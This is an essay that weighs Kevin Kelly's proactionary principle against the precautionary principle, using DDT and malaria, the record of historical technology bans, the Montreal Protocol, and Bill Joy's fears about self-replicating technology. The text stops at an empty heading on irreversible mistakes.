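# Kevin Kelly's proactionary principle and the precautionary principle

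## The two principles and Kelly's argument for testing in use

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a suspected harm before scientists have proved it. Governments have written versions of it into environmental treaties, European Union law and the codes of a few American cities. Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism (the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology), drew up the rival proactionary principle in 2004 and 2005 to protect the freedom to innovate. Kevin Kelly then adapted More's principle into a rule about testing, under which people should judge a technology by using, monitoring and correcting it.

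Kelly was an editor of the Whole Earth Catalog, a guide to useful tools, and helped found Wired magazine in 1992. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) treats all human technologies as one interdependent system with tendencies of its own, which he calls the technium. For example, people use saws to cut hammer handles and hammers to pound saw blades. He thinks people can shape the technium but cannot stop it. This belief influences everything described below, since someone who expects a technology to arrive anyway has little use for a rule about whether to allow it.

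### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle predates the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which Kelly gives as its origin. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) traces it to the international environmental initiatives of the 1970s and to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German environmental policy in the 1980s. But the Rio wording matters most, because more states have accepted it than any other.

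Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation "where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage". This is weak precaution, and a regulator who follows it may still conclude that no available measure is worth its cost. Strong precaution prohibits an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe.

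Kelly quotes a version of each. He starts his quotation from the Rio text at "lack of full scientific certainty", which leaves out the threshold of serious or irreversible damage, so the rule seems to cover any suspected harm to the environment, however small or temporary. He then gives what he calls a recent version, under which any activity that might do significant harm "should be prohibited unless the proponent" can show that the risk is negligible. His notes give no source for it, but the wording comes from Stewart's *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*. Stewart opposes strong precaution and calls it conceptually unsound, so Kelly's example of it is a critic's formulation rather than the text of a treaty.

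Kelly also claims that all versions of the precautionary principle say a technology must be "proven to be safe" before it spreads. This is false of the Rio Declaration, which assigns no burden of proof. More's essay *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), though hostile to precaution, does not include proof of safety among the elements common to all versions. It lists a possible harm, scientific uncertainty about cause and effect, and a justification for taking precautionary measures. In the European Union, novelty alone does not trigger the principle. *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* (2019) reports that the European Commission's guidance of 2000 presupposes that someone has already identified potentially dangerous effects and that a scientific evaluation has left the risk unsettled.

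Still, others shared Kelly's reading. In 1998 a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, issued a widely quoted statement of the principle. SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) lists a burden of proof on the proponents of an activity among the principle's key elements. The Wikipedia article *Precautionary principle*, as it stood in 2009, said that every definition put the burden of proof there. Kelly's description fits strong precaution and was common when he wrote, but it does not fit the version that most governments signed, so his argument, if it works, applies only to strong precaution.

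There is also a serious reason for strong precaution. *The Precautionary Principle in Action*, a handbook by the principle's supporters, objects that the public has usually had to prove a substance dangerous, so that action comes only after significant proof of harm, "at which point it may be too late".

### Why tests before release miss the main harms

Kelly starts from the premise that inventors are bad at predicting how their inventions will be used. A year after Thomas Edison built the first phonograph, he listed possible uses for it, including dictation, talking clocks and recording the words of dying people. He added recorded music at the end, almost as an afterthought.

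According to Kelly, harms are just as hard to foresee, because the worst are usually second-order effects, which appear only when a technology is in wide use and interacts with others. His main example is the car. People worried that the first cars would hurt their occupants if the engine exploded or the brakes failed. An engineer can check for both problems with a single car. But no engineer could have foreseen traffic jams, long commutes or the accumulated exhaust of hundreds of thousands of vehicles by examining just one.

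Technologies are also hard to forecast because they interact. Kelly cites a 2005 review of the US Office of Technology Assessment, which had closed ten years before. Its reviewers thought that analysts could plausibly forecast a specific, mature technology, such as a reactor or a drug, but could not do the same for the "interacting subsets of technologies" that had the power to transform society. Technologies also change after release. Aspirin is the same molecule that Bayer sold a century ago, but Kelly counts it as a different technology because people now live longer, take it daily and combine it with other drugs.

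If this is right, tests before release will catch the first-order effects and miss most of the others. Nobody can ever declare a technology "proven safe", because its users and surroundings keep changing it. Waiting does not help, because the missing evidence comes only from use. In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly adds that inaction has downsides too, which may take years to become visible and should be counted. He concludes that we should try a new idea immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists.

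Kelly makes a strong case that testing has limits, but a weaker one for what to do about them. Some terrible harms are first-order. Thalidomide, which Kelly mentions, injured the unborn children of women who took it, and would have done so even if few people had used it. A rule based on harms like traffic jams, which appear only when many people use a technology, gives no reason to relax drug trials.

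Kelly recommends prototypes, then pilot programmes, then wider release. But if second-order effects appear only when a technology is nearly ubiquitous, pilot programmes will miss them, as laboratory tests do, and they will emerge when the technology is hardest to change. People had already built the suburbs by the time anyone could measure what cars did to cities. Kelly's method therefore depends heavily on how well society can correct mistakes late.

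Kelly also complains that precaution is biased against the new. A rule that demands proof of safety only from new technologies "grandfathers in" the risks of existing ones. Crops grown without pesticides produce more of their own toxins against insects, and nobody has to show that these are safe. Nobody compares new plastic water pipes with old metal ones. He makes the same complaint about DDT and malaria.

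Kelly's other complaint concerns substitute risks, the new hazards that safety measures create. He writes that most replacements for asbestos are at least as toxic, and that removing asbestos from a building is more dangerous than leaving it there. Extra guards at an airport mean more people with access to its critical areas. He cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied 50 large technological accidents and concluded that safety devices often create new ways for systems to fail. These are good points against any rule that considers only the risks of the new thing. They are weaker against Rio, which calls for cost-effective measures, because a measure that caused more harm than it prevented would hardly qualify.

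### The five proactions

Kelly sets out his own rule as five guidelines, the proactions. The first is anticipation, in which developers write scenarios, run models and controlled experiments, and try to imagine "as many horrors as glories". They also ask what would happen if everyone had the technology for free, which is the closest Kelly comes to a method of looking for second-order effects in advance. But the purpose of anticipation is rehearsal, and it "should not be a judgment". Taken at face value, this lets a regulator prepare for a bad forecast but not refuse a technology because of one.

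Kelly would replace a single test before release with continual assessment. Developers would build measurement into their products, so that daily use becomes a large experiment. They would look separately at particular neighbourhoods, ethnic groups or gene pools, because an average could hide harm to any one of them. Citizens would organise their own surveys. Regulators would monitor products indefinitely instead of making a licensing decision.

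Prioritization of risks means ranking known and proven threats above hypothetical ones, and judging the risks of nature and of inaction by the same standard as the risks of technology. This is mostly common sense, but a kind of harm that has never happened before is hypothetical by definition, so it ranks below proven threats however bad it would be.

Kelly's guideline on rapid correction of harm requires developers to expect trouble, fix it quickly and pay compensation in proportion to actual damage, while regulators penalise no one for potential harm. His model is the software industry, where a bug is a reason to improve a product, not abandon it. He would treat unintended consequences elsewhere the same way, "even fatal ones". He admits that software companies do not pay rapid restitution. This is a large concession because it means his model industry follows only half of the guideline.

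Kelly's last recommendation is to redirect technologies instead of prohibiting them. He holds that bans do not work, so society should find a better use for a dubious technology, or change its defaults or its owners. For example, a regulator could move DDT from cotton fields to the inside walls of houses but should not try to abolish it.

Kelly's undated post on The Technium lists the same five guidelines. It was probably written between 2006 and 2010, since it mentions More's 2005 revision and Kelly's review of past bans, which he presented on the blog in February 2006, and the book reuses many of its sentences. The differences between the post and the book are mostly small. The post credits the remark about foreseeing cars but not traffic jams to Arthur C. Clarke, while the book credits Isaac Asimov, apparently in error, since its own source note cites Clarke. A more substantive change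 is in the fourth guideline, which the post calls rapid *restitution* of harm and centres on compensation, whereas the book calls it rapid *correction* and brings in the software model. The two differ when a loss can't be undone, because a company can still compensate people for it but can't correct it.

### The Amish as a worked example

Kelly's best example of the method is the Old Order Amish, the Christian farming communities known for their horse-drawn buggies. He credits them with four levels of testing. First, they discuss what a new device is likely to do to the community, such as whether a farmer who buys solar panels to pump water will soon be running a refrigerator. Second, they watch what happens to a few early adopters. Third, if they dislike the result, the elders remove the technology and observe whether the community is better off without it. Fourth, they keep the question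 open, and after a hundred years they are still debating cars and telephones.

Mobile phones went through this process. Kelly heard that two ministers who worked as contractors asked for permission to use them. The bishops were reluctant and proposed keeping the phones in the hired drivers' vans as a compromise. The community watched, the arrangement seemed to work, and others took it up. The bishops could still say no years later. The community also tried credit cards, but the bishops then noticed overspending and farmers in debt, and the elders ruled against the cards.

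The Amish procedure is attractive, but it is an odd example to use in support of the five proactions, because its third step is removal. Kelly sums up the Amish motto as "try first and relinquish later, if need be", yet thirty pages later he writes that relinquishing dubious technologies does not work. He partly sees the difficulty, remarking that the rest of us are good at trying things and bad at giving them up, and that he knows of no other society that has managed it. Without the power to remove a technology, though, the Amish trial would only delay its adoption.

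The Amish are also more precautionary than Kelly makes them sound. Their default for a new thing is "not yet", and an early adopter needs a bishop's permission. Kelly estimates that they live about fifty years behind their neighbours, and after that long "the benefits and costs are clear". By then, the rest of America has used the technology widely enough to reveal its second-order effects. When a technology is new to everyone, there are no earlier users to learn from.

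### What Kelly left out of More's principle

More's principle came out of the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate that the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, held from 15 to 29 February 2004 in response to *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council. In its *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), issued the day before the summit opened, the institute promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the precautionary principle. Kelly writes that More began with ten guidelines, but version 1.0 of More's *The Proactionary Principle* has seven. The ten appear in their fullest form in More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a November 2005 draft circulated for comment.

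| The ten principles, November 2005 | Nearest of the five proactions |
|---|---|
| 1. Guard the freedom to innovate; the burden of proof falls on those who propose restrictions | None |
| 2. Use objective, explicit methods | Anticipation, in part |
| 3. Consider all options, including no action, and follow-on effects | Anticipation; prioritization |
| 4. Stay open to all affected parties | Continual assessment, in part |
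| 5. Keep methods simple | None |
| 6. Rank the risks: known before hypothetical, irreversible or persistent before transient | Prioritization, without irreversibility |
| 7. Restrict only where probability and severity are both significant, and in proportion | None |
| 8. Respect people's different tradeoffs | None |
| 9. Treat natural and technological risks alike | Prioritization |
| 10. Set a trigger for revisiting decisions | Continual assessment |

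More states explicitly who must produce the evidence, which Kelly's list does not specify. In other respects, More is the more moderate of the two. His seventh principle allows restrictive measures against a probable and severe harm, while Kelly's fifth proaction rules out prohibition altogether.

The most important idea missing from Kelly's list is irreversibility, which is also missing from his quotation from Rio. More includes it but gives it little emphasis, placing it at the very end of his sixth principle, after clauses that favour immediate threats over distant ones and known threats over hypothetical ones. Kelly's omission matters because trying, watching and correcting is a sound policy only where correction is possible. He is aware of the problem, and observes that released copies of self-replicating technology "are hard to take back", but he does not add a guideline to deal with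 it.

### Precaution as a rule and as a process

The best-known objection to strong precaution, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that it contradicts itself. Every regulation creates some risk of its own, so a principle that forbids risky steps must forbid both the regulation it demands and doing nothing. In *Precautions & nature* he describes it as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". One of his examples is slow drug approval. Long trials protect patients from bad medicines but keep good medicines from other patients, so precaution supports both long trials and short ones.

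Kelly quotes Sunstein's conclusion that the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all" directly after More's remark that it is very good at stopping technological progress. Taken literally, these criticisms conflict, because a rule that leads nowhere does not reliably stop anything. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only when its users look at a few of the risks and ignore the rest. If they look only at the risks of new technology, the principle obstructs progress, as More describes. Sunstein exempts weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, and says no reasonable person could object to them.

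Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, defends precaution by redefining its purpose. He sorts incomplete knowledge by whether we know what could happen and how likely it is. With *risk*, we know both, and ordinary risk assessment works. With *uncertainty*, we know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for probabilities. With *ambiguity*, people disagree over how to describe or value the outcomes, and may still disagree after they have occurred. With *ignorance*, we cannot fully describe either the outcomes or their likelihoods. The damage to the ozone layer was a case of ignorance because nobody had thought of the mechanism that caused it.

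We are largely ignorant, in this sense, of Kelly's second-order effects, so he and Stirling begin from nearly the same premise. Kelly infers that we should start using the technology, while Stirling infers that we should widen the inquiry before and during use by comparing alternatives, questioning the claimed benefits as well as the risks, and favouring options that are reversible and flexible. Stirling also wants a shift from theoretical modelling to systematic monitoring, which is very close to Kelly's second proaction. He points out that precautionary measures include labelling, licensing, containment and liability as well as bans. These measures steer innovation, because holding back one technology helps its competitors, as limits on nuclear power help renewable energy.

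Stirling replies to the charge of bias that precaution, properly applied, covers every option, including doing nothing. This is a good answer to Kelly, but it concedes something to Sunstein, because a principle applied equally to all options no longer determines which to choose. Stirling accepts this and considers precaution "more important as an epistemic and deliberative process" than as a rule for making decisions. He also acknowledges that officials sometimes apply it selectively, and that applying it well takes money and time. He is defending precaution at its best, not the most rigid form of it that Kelly attacks.

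Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, think the two principles differ less than they seem to. Max More would not have anyone act in total ignorance, and the European Commission requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, consistent and informed by cost-benefit analysis. Both sides want evidence but differ over how much to gather before acting. The principles also do not settle particular cases. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking (hydraulic fracturing, which forces fluid into rock to release oil and gas) and proactionary about wind and solar power. People tend to choose whichever principle suits their existing values, and Holbrook and Briggle conclude that principles can guide judgment but cannot replace it.

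That seems right about how officials use the principles, but a difference of degree can still be large. Fracking is their own example. The engineers who first tried it in Kansas in 1947 had sensible grounds for continuing, and two years later treated wells were producing 75% more on average. Those trials measured output but not what the chemicals might do to groundwater, and by 2010 companies had carried out 2.5 million treatments worldwide. While the groundwater question stays open, strong precaution stops the drilling and deprives people of the gas, whereas Kelly's rule lets drilling continue under observation and leaves the risk with the people who drink the water.

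## DDT and the history of technology bans

Kelly advises redirecting technologies instead of prohibiting them because, he claims, history shows that bans do not work. His evidence is the story of the insecticide DDT and a survey of bans over the past thousand years. Neither supports the claim as well as he thinks, though the DDT story includes a failure that defenders of precaution have to answer for.

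In Kelly's account, health workers in the 1950s reduced malaria by 70% by spraying DDT inside houses. It worked so well that farmers sprayed it by the ton on cotton fields, and its by-products got into the water and then into the fat of animals. Biologists blamed it for falling reproduction among some predatory birds and for local die-offs of fish. The United States banned DDT in 1972, and other countries followed. Malaria in Asia and Africa then returned to its old levels, aid agencies refused to pay for household spraying, and 91 countries signed a treaty to phase out DDT, although nobody had shown that it hurt people. Kelly concludes that DDT, a disaster on cotton but a "public-health hero" in the home, needed to be put to better use.

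Kelly says malaria causes 300 to 500 million infections and 2 million deaths a year. allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026) gives estimates for 2024 of 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths, mostly of African children. That is far fewer deaths, but still enough that a mistake about DDT could do great harm.

### What the 1972 order banned

The American ban was narrower than Kelly suggests. In June 1972, William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cancelled nearly all DDT registrations, effective at the end of the year. According to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), he made exceptions for public health, quarantine and a few minor crop uses, and allowed manufacturers to export DDT. So the order did not stop anyone from spraying houses against malaria, in America or abroad.

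American use of DDT had also been falling, from a peak of nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, most of it on cotton. The agency attributed the decline to several causes, including resistant insects, better pesticides, public worry about side effects and government restrictions that began in 1969.

The order is also not a clear case of strong precaution. Ruckelshaus acted after three years of government inquiries and nearly three decades of use. There was substantial evidence that DDT damaged wildlife, though harm to people was only suspected. Edmund Sweeney, the judge who ran the agency's hearings, concluded that DDT was not hazardous to humans and that people could use it without harming wildlife. Ruckelshaus overruled him, but he did weigh the benefits, and the United States had no malaria left to control. *What the World Needs Now Is DDT* (Rosenberg, 2004), the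 magazine article that Kelly cites for the treaty, reports that Ruckelshaus later said he would have decided differently in Sri Lanka, where the benefits outweighed the risks.

In one respect, DDT is a fair example of Kelly's own method, since people tried it, the worst effects appeared only after mass use, and a regulator corrected the mistake. But by then Americans had applied about 675,000 tons, and the correction was a ban. The ban also reduced DDT in food faster than in people's bodies. According to EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975), the amount of DDT in the American diet fell by 86% between 1970 and 1973, while the concentration in human fat fell by only about a quarter between 1971 and 1973.

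### Why malaria returned

Some of the largest malaria epidemics began before the DDT bans, whereas in Kelly's version the bans came first. In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) reviewed 75 episodes in which malaria rose again after control measures had suppressed it. Those in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Pakistan all began between 1963 and 1967. In the literature, 91% of the 75 episodes were attributed at least partly to weakened control programmes, most often because money ran short, and 32% at least partly to technical problems such as resistance to insecticides or drugs. These percentages are rough, since only 16% of the suggested causes were supported by any detailed analysis.

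India cut its malaria cases from an estimated 100 million a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965, using DDT supplied by the American aid agency USAID. When the American commitment ended, India could neither buy nor make enough insecticide, and in 1965–66 its supply fell more than 30% short. By 1976 it had over 6 million cases. India did suffer from a lack of DDT, but the cause was its budget, not a ban. *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India* also attributes the resurgence to resistant mosquitoes, rapid urbanisation and poor administration.

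Mosquitoes' resistance to DDT further complicates Kelly's story. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* counts more than 50 species of *Anopheles*, the mosquitoes that carry malaria, in which scientists have reported resistance. They considered farm spraying a major cause, because many of these mosquitoes breed on farmland. If they were right, banning crop spraying helps keep DDT useful in houses. Resistance matters more in some places than others, however. It is a standard explanation for the failure of the WHO's eradication campaign of 1955 to 1969, but *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* finds little evidence for it in Africa.

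Kelly's claims about the 1990s are better supported. The South African province of KwaZulu-Natal stopped spraying DDT in 1996, partly under pressure from other countries, and switched to an insecticide that the local mosquitoes turned out to resist. In March 2000, more than 7,000 people came to the clinic in the town of Ndumo with malaria. The province went back to DDT that year, and in March 2003 the clinic treated nine cases.

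Rosenberg also found that donors were rarely willing to pay for DDT. USAID had financed none, and donors had told many African scientists and health officials that money for it would be hard to get. Kelly gets a detail wrong when he writes that the World Bank blocked household spraying in Africa. The refusal Rosenberg describes was in Ecuador, and the only donor-funded DDT programme she found was in Eritrea, where the bank itself supported it.

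No law required donors to refuse to fund DDT. American officials feared it would be a double standard to buy Africans a pesticide they would not allow at home, and environmental units at the World Bank and elsewhere considered DDT's risks but not its benefits. Sunstein criticises this kind of selective attention, which probably led to many deaths. It is Kelly's best evidence against precaution, at least as officials practise it.

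### The Stockholm Convention and DDT's better job

The treaty that Kelly dates to 1991 is the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, which covers toxic chemicals that last for years and build up in living things. The text in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) is dated 22 May 2001. Rosenberg gives the right year, so Kelly probably miswrote it.

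His other mistake matters more. The treaty has one annex for chemicals governments must eliminate and another for chemicals they must restrict, and DDT is in the second. A country may make or use it against disease-carrying insects if it joins a public register, follows WHO guidance and has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. A country that finds it needs DDT can join the register simply by giving notice. Users report every three years, and the member governments regularly review whether anyone still needs the chemical. The treaty's stated goal is to eliminate DDT eventually, but it sets no deadline. Janet Raloff reported in Science News that the World Wildlife Fund had campaigned for a 2007 deadline.

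Kelly leaves out the exemption, which Rosenberg mentions. She also thought, plausibly, that the goal of a phase-out gave donors one more reason not to pay. Still, the treaty has much of what Kelly asks for in his proactions. It moves DDT to a better use and requires continual assessment of that use. Experts repeat the assessment every two years, and the Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT* took place in Geneva in September 2026 as part of it.

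The WHO's position has changed more than once. In 2006, four years before Kelly's book, it publicly endorsed DDT for indoor spraying. In its August 2025 guidelines, the WHO (2025) still strongly recommended indoor spraying but called DDT "a last resort, not a first choice", because health workers can now choose from several other classes of insecticide. The WHO has since replaced that edition with one that lists no changes on spraying.

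Few countries now choose to use DDT. Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues report in *DDT* (2025) that use for disease control fell from 6,170 tonnes in 2008 to 369 tonnes in 2023, when only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still sprayed it. Resistance to DDT was a major reason other countries switched to alternatives. South Africa and Zimbabwe have kept DDT largely because most alternatives cost more.

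Evidence about human health has also moved against Kelly since 2010. He wrote that DDT "had never been shown to hurt humans". In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the WHO, reclassified DDT from possibly to probably carcinogenic to humans (Group 2A). It found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals but only limited evidence in people. The classification reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so it does not mean that a sprayed house is very dangerous. A greater difficulty for Kelly is that some of the concern is about indoor spraying itself. Van den Berg and colleagues cite a WHO assessment which found that exposure in some areas exceeded levels of potential concern, particularly for unborn children, breastfed infants and spray workers. A family in a malarial district may reasonably accept that risk if it has no good alternative.

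DDT was both redirected and prohibited. It is now used only in households against malaria because governments forbade farmers to use it. Redirection is also hard to separate from prohibition on Kelly's own terms. When he introduces his survey of bans, he counts laws that confine a technology to "narrow purposes" as a form of prohibition, and he recommends confining DDT in this way.

### Forty bans in a thousand years

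Kelly compiled the survey with Michele McGinnis in 2004 and first presented it in *The Futility of Prohibition* on The Technium. He looked for official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group. He left out bans by small localities and technologies that people merely ignored. He found about 40 cases in a thousand years.

Japan under the shoguns outlawed guns for three centuries, and Ming China did the same with exploration ships. The guild of scribes kept the printing press out of Paris, but only for 20 years. Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139, yet it remained the dominant hand-held missile weapon of the High Middle Ages. In 1299 officials in Florence forbade bankers to use Arabic numerals in their accounts, while the rest of Italy eagerly adopted them.

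Kelly concludes from cases like these that large bans are rare and hard to enforce, that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another, and that technologies "can be postponed but not stopped". He adds that bans are getting shorter as technology speeds up. If he is right, this counts against giving up nanotechnology or pausing AI as much as against banning a pesticide.

The evidence that bans are getting shorter is a chart of each ban's length against the year it began. The chart includes only bans that have ended, which is a serious flaw because such a chart will slope downwards at the recent end whether or not bans are getting shorter.

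A ban can appear on the chart only if it lasted no longer than the time between its start and the close of the survey. With data from 2004, a ban begun in 1950 can have a recorded length of at most 54 years, and one begun in 1990 at most 14. Even if Kelly had updated the data to 2010, when the book came out, the limits would be only 60 and 20 years.

This can make bans seem to have become much shorter even if their lengths haven't changed in a thousand years. If half the bans begun in every period lasted 10 years and half lasted 100, the chart would include both kinds for 1500, with an average of 55 years. For 1950, it would include only the short ones, with an average of 10 years, because the long ones would not end until 2050.

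Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They keep those patients in the data and record that they survived at least until then. Kelly could have done the same with bans still in force.

The flaw does less damage to the older part of the chart, since a ban begun in 1700 had three centuries to run its course. Bans may really have become shorter between the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century. But Kelly says that only a handful of bans lasted several hundred years, so a few doubtful dates could change the trend. At least one is doubtful, since The Technium gives the length of Japan's gun ban as one century and the book gives it as three.

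Kelly calls these bans postponements, but he finds that most of them last about as long as a technology normally takes to become obsolete. A ban that lasts until nobody wants the technology any more has succeeded. Many of his early cases, such as the French ban on machine-made cotton, were attempts to protect incomes. A guild's failure to keep out cheaper products is weak evidence about whether governments can keep out dangerous technologies.

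### Bans that have lasted

Kelly writes that the "only worldwide relinquishment that seems to be working" is the reduction in nuclear weapons, from 65,000 in 1986 to 20,000. Three pages later he mentions that Freon, a refrigerant, damaged the ozone layer, but does not mention the treaty that phased it out.

Kelly's best reply to such cases is that he does not oppose all regulation. "Once a consensus forms, we can regulate reasonably", he writes, giving lead in petrol, tobacco and seat belts as examples. On this reading, he objects only to bans that come before the evidence, so the timing of a ban matters as well as whether it held.

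Governments acted early when they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the family of gases that includes Freon, could destroy ozone, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. But scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole when the treaty was signed, and the decisive measurements came out over the following months. The original treaty only required governments to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they tightened it to a full phase-out as the evidence improved. This approach is a better model of precaution than either the strong version of the precautionary principle or Kelly's caricature of it.

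Governments have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty controls, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066. But in the 2010s, factories in eastern China illegally produced one of the banned gases until atmospheric monitoring exposed them. Some of the substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, an example of Kelly's substitute risks, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

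The Biological Weapons Convention has a more mixed record. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but allows vaccine research and other peaceful work. Nearly every country has joined, and no government openly claims to have such weapons. But the treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. For a time the ban did drive the technology underground, as Kelly would predict. His test of scientific consensus hardly applies, because nobody doubted that the weapons would kill. Governments banned them without waiting to see what the weapons of the 1960s would do in a war.

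Leaded petrol fits Kelly's reply best, because governments were slow to ban it. Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021, and some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. In the United States, the level of lead in children's blood has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, largely because of the phase-out. Leaded petrol and CFCs were both technologies, and governments have all but eliminated them. A supporter of Kelly could fairly point out that drivers kept their cars and households kept their refrigerators. Bans are much easier to sustain when something else can do the same job.

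Waiting for consensus on leaded petrol did serious harm. Doctors warned against it in the 1920s, after workers making the lead additive had died of lead poisoning. In 1926 an American government committee found no good grounds for prohibiting it and recommended further study, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research. The United States did not start to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and did so partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars.

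## Self-replicating technology: Bill Joy's call to stop and Kelly's answer

A technology that copies itself is the hardest case for a rule that relies on correcting mistakes after they appear. Governments could end the use of leaded petrol because somebody had to manufacture every litre, but closing factories would not stop a technology that makes its own copies. Kelly takes up this case soon after he sets out his five proactions. He was answering Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had called on scientists to give up such technologies.

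### What Joy wanted to give up

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds devices from individual atoms and molecules. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that a small group, or even one person, could misuse the new technologies without either, because they require little besides knowledge.

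Joy's main fear about genetic engineering was a designed plague, released by an army, by a terrorist or by accident. His main fear about nanotechnology was "gray goo", tiny replicators that could outcompete plants and bacteria and destroy the biosphere. He also thought engineers might build an intelligent robot by 2030, and that it could soon make improved copies of itself.

Joy considered building defences, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the planet, but thought the defence might itself attack the biosphere. That left relinquishment, or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He did not want to abandon whole fields. For example, he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took care. But he never said exactly which research should be restricted, which is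 a serious gap in his proposal.

Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, made before the treaty of 1972. By his account, the Americans realised that the weapons would be very hard to create but easy for others to copy. This is a good precedent for deciding to stop but a poor one for enforcement, because the treaty did not stop the Soviet programme. Joy wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale. He admitted that his three fields would be harder to police, because companies were pursuing them for profit and inspections would threaten privacy and trade secrets.

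Joy worried less about computers. He had worked on networks for 25 years and thought replicating software could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. This part of the essay is outdated, since software can now do far more than it could in 2000.

### The try-atorium

Kelly agreed with Joy about much of the danger. He added a fourth field, information, in which he included computer viruses and artificial minds. He thought gray goo unlikely but expected a few kinds of nanotechnology to breed in the wild, perhaps permanently. He also reported computer security experts' claim that none of the thousands of self-replicating worms and viruses had ever gone extinct.

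He nevertheless called a moratorium "exactly the wrong thing to do". In his view these technologies are inevitable, and a ban only drives them underground, where their worst traits emerge. He proposed a "try-atorium" instead, in which people create the technologies, turn them on and engage with them from the start. He wrote that high-risk technologies need more investment and more chances so that people can discover their strengths. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, had already given a similar answer in *Promise and Peril* (2000), published six months after Joy's essay. He called these developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

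Kelly thought that even when a technology is inevitable, people can still decide a lot about it. He expected genetically engineered crops to spread everywhere, but thought people could choose whether the innovations were public or private, and whether their designers planned for generations or for the next business quarter. These are real choices, and a society that puts all its effort into a failing ban may neglect them. But the record of bans does not show that every dangerous technology will arrive whatever governments do, and even a delay is useful if somebody uses it to prepare.

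Kelly compares the work ahead to raising a child. Parents reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, and they usually raise a decent adult, so Kelly concludes that we can train our machines too. The comparison leaves out what made Joy anxious, because a child takes nearly two decades to grow up, is weaker than its parents for most of that time, and cannot copy itself. It also doesn't help much with an engineered virus, which nobody can train after its release.

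### Amplification and acceleration

Kelly concedes that self-replication adds two difficulties to the usual ones. One is amplification, in which each generation magnifies a tiny effect, as a microphone and a loudspeaker turn a whisper into a screech. The other is acceleration, in which the technology affects the world faster and faster. Together they push the effects so far into the future that it becomes harder to "test and try the technology out in the present".

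As a simple model, suppose that exposure to a technology, measured in copies or users, doubles every *T*, and that people need a time *L* to detect and correct a harm. By the time they correct it, exposure has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). The numbers below are illustrative.

| Doubling time (*T*) | Time to detect and correct (*L*) | Growth before correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 2 times |
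| 3 months | 1 year | 16 times |
| 1 month | 1 year | 4,096 times |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 times |

The risk depends on the ratio of the time people take to correct a technology, *L*, to the time it takes to spread, *T*. A technology that spreads in months is no worse than one that spreads over years, provided that people correct it proportionally faster. This favours Kelly's software model, since a company that can update every copy overnight has a very small *L*. Acceleration weakens his case, because it shortens *T* while courts and regulators still work at their usual speed. This comparison is crude, because no real technology doubles forever and a correction may not reach every copy.

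The model also supports Kelly's case for starting early. If exposure will grow 4,096-fold before anyone can fix a fault, it is much better to begin with ten copies, which become about 41,000, than with ten thousand, which become about 41 million. But this is an argument for small trials that people can shut down, and by Kelly's own account small trials don't reveal second-order effects. He also writes that the most important consequences of these technologies "won't be visible for generations", which weakens the argument further. If a harm takes 25 years to notice, exposure that doubles only every five years will still have grown 32-fold.

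### When a mistake is final

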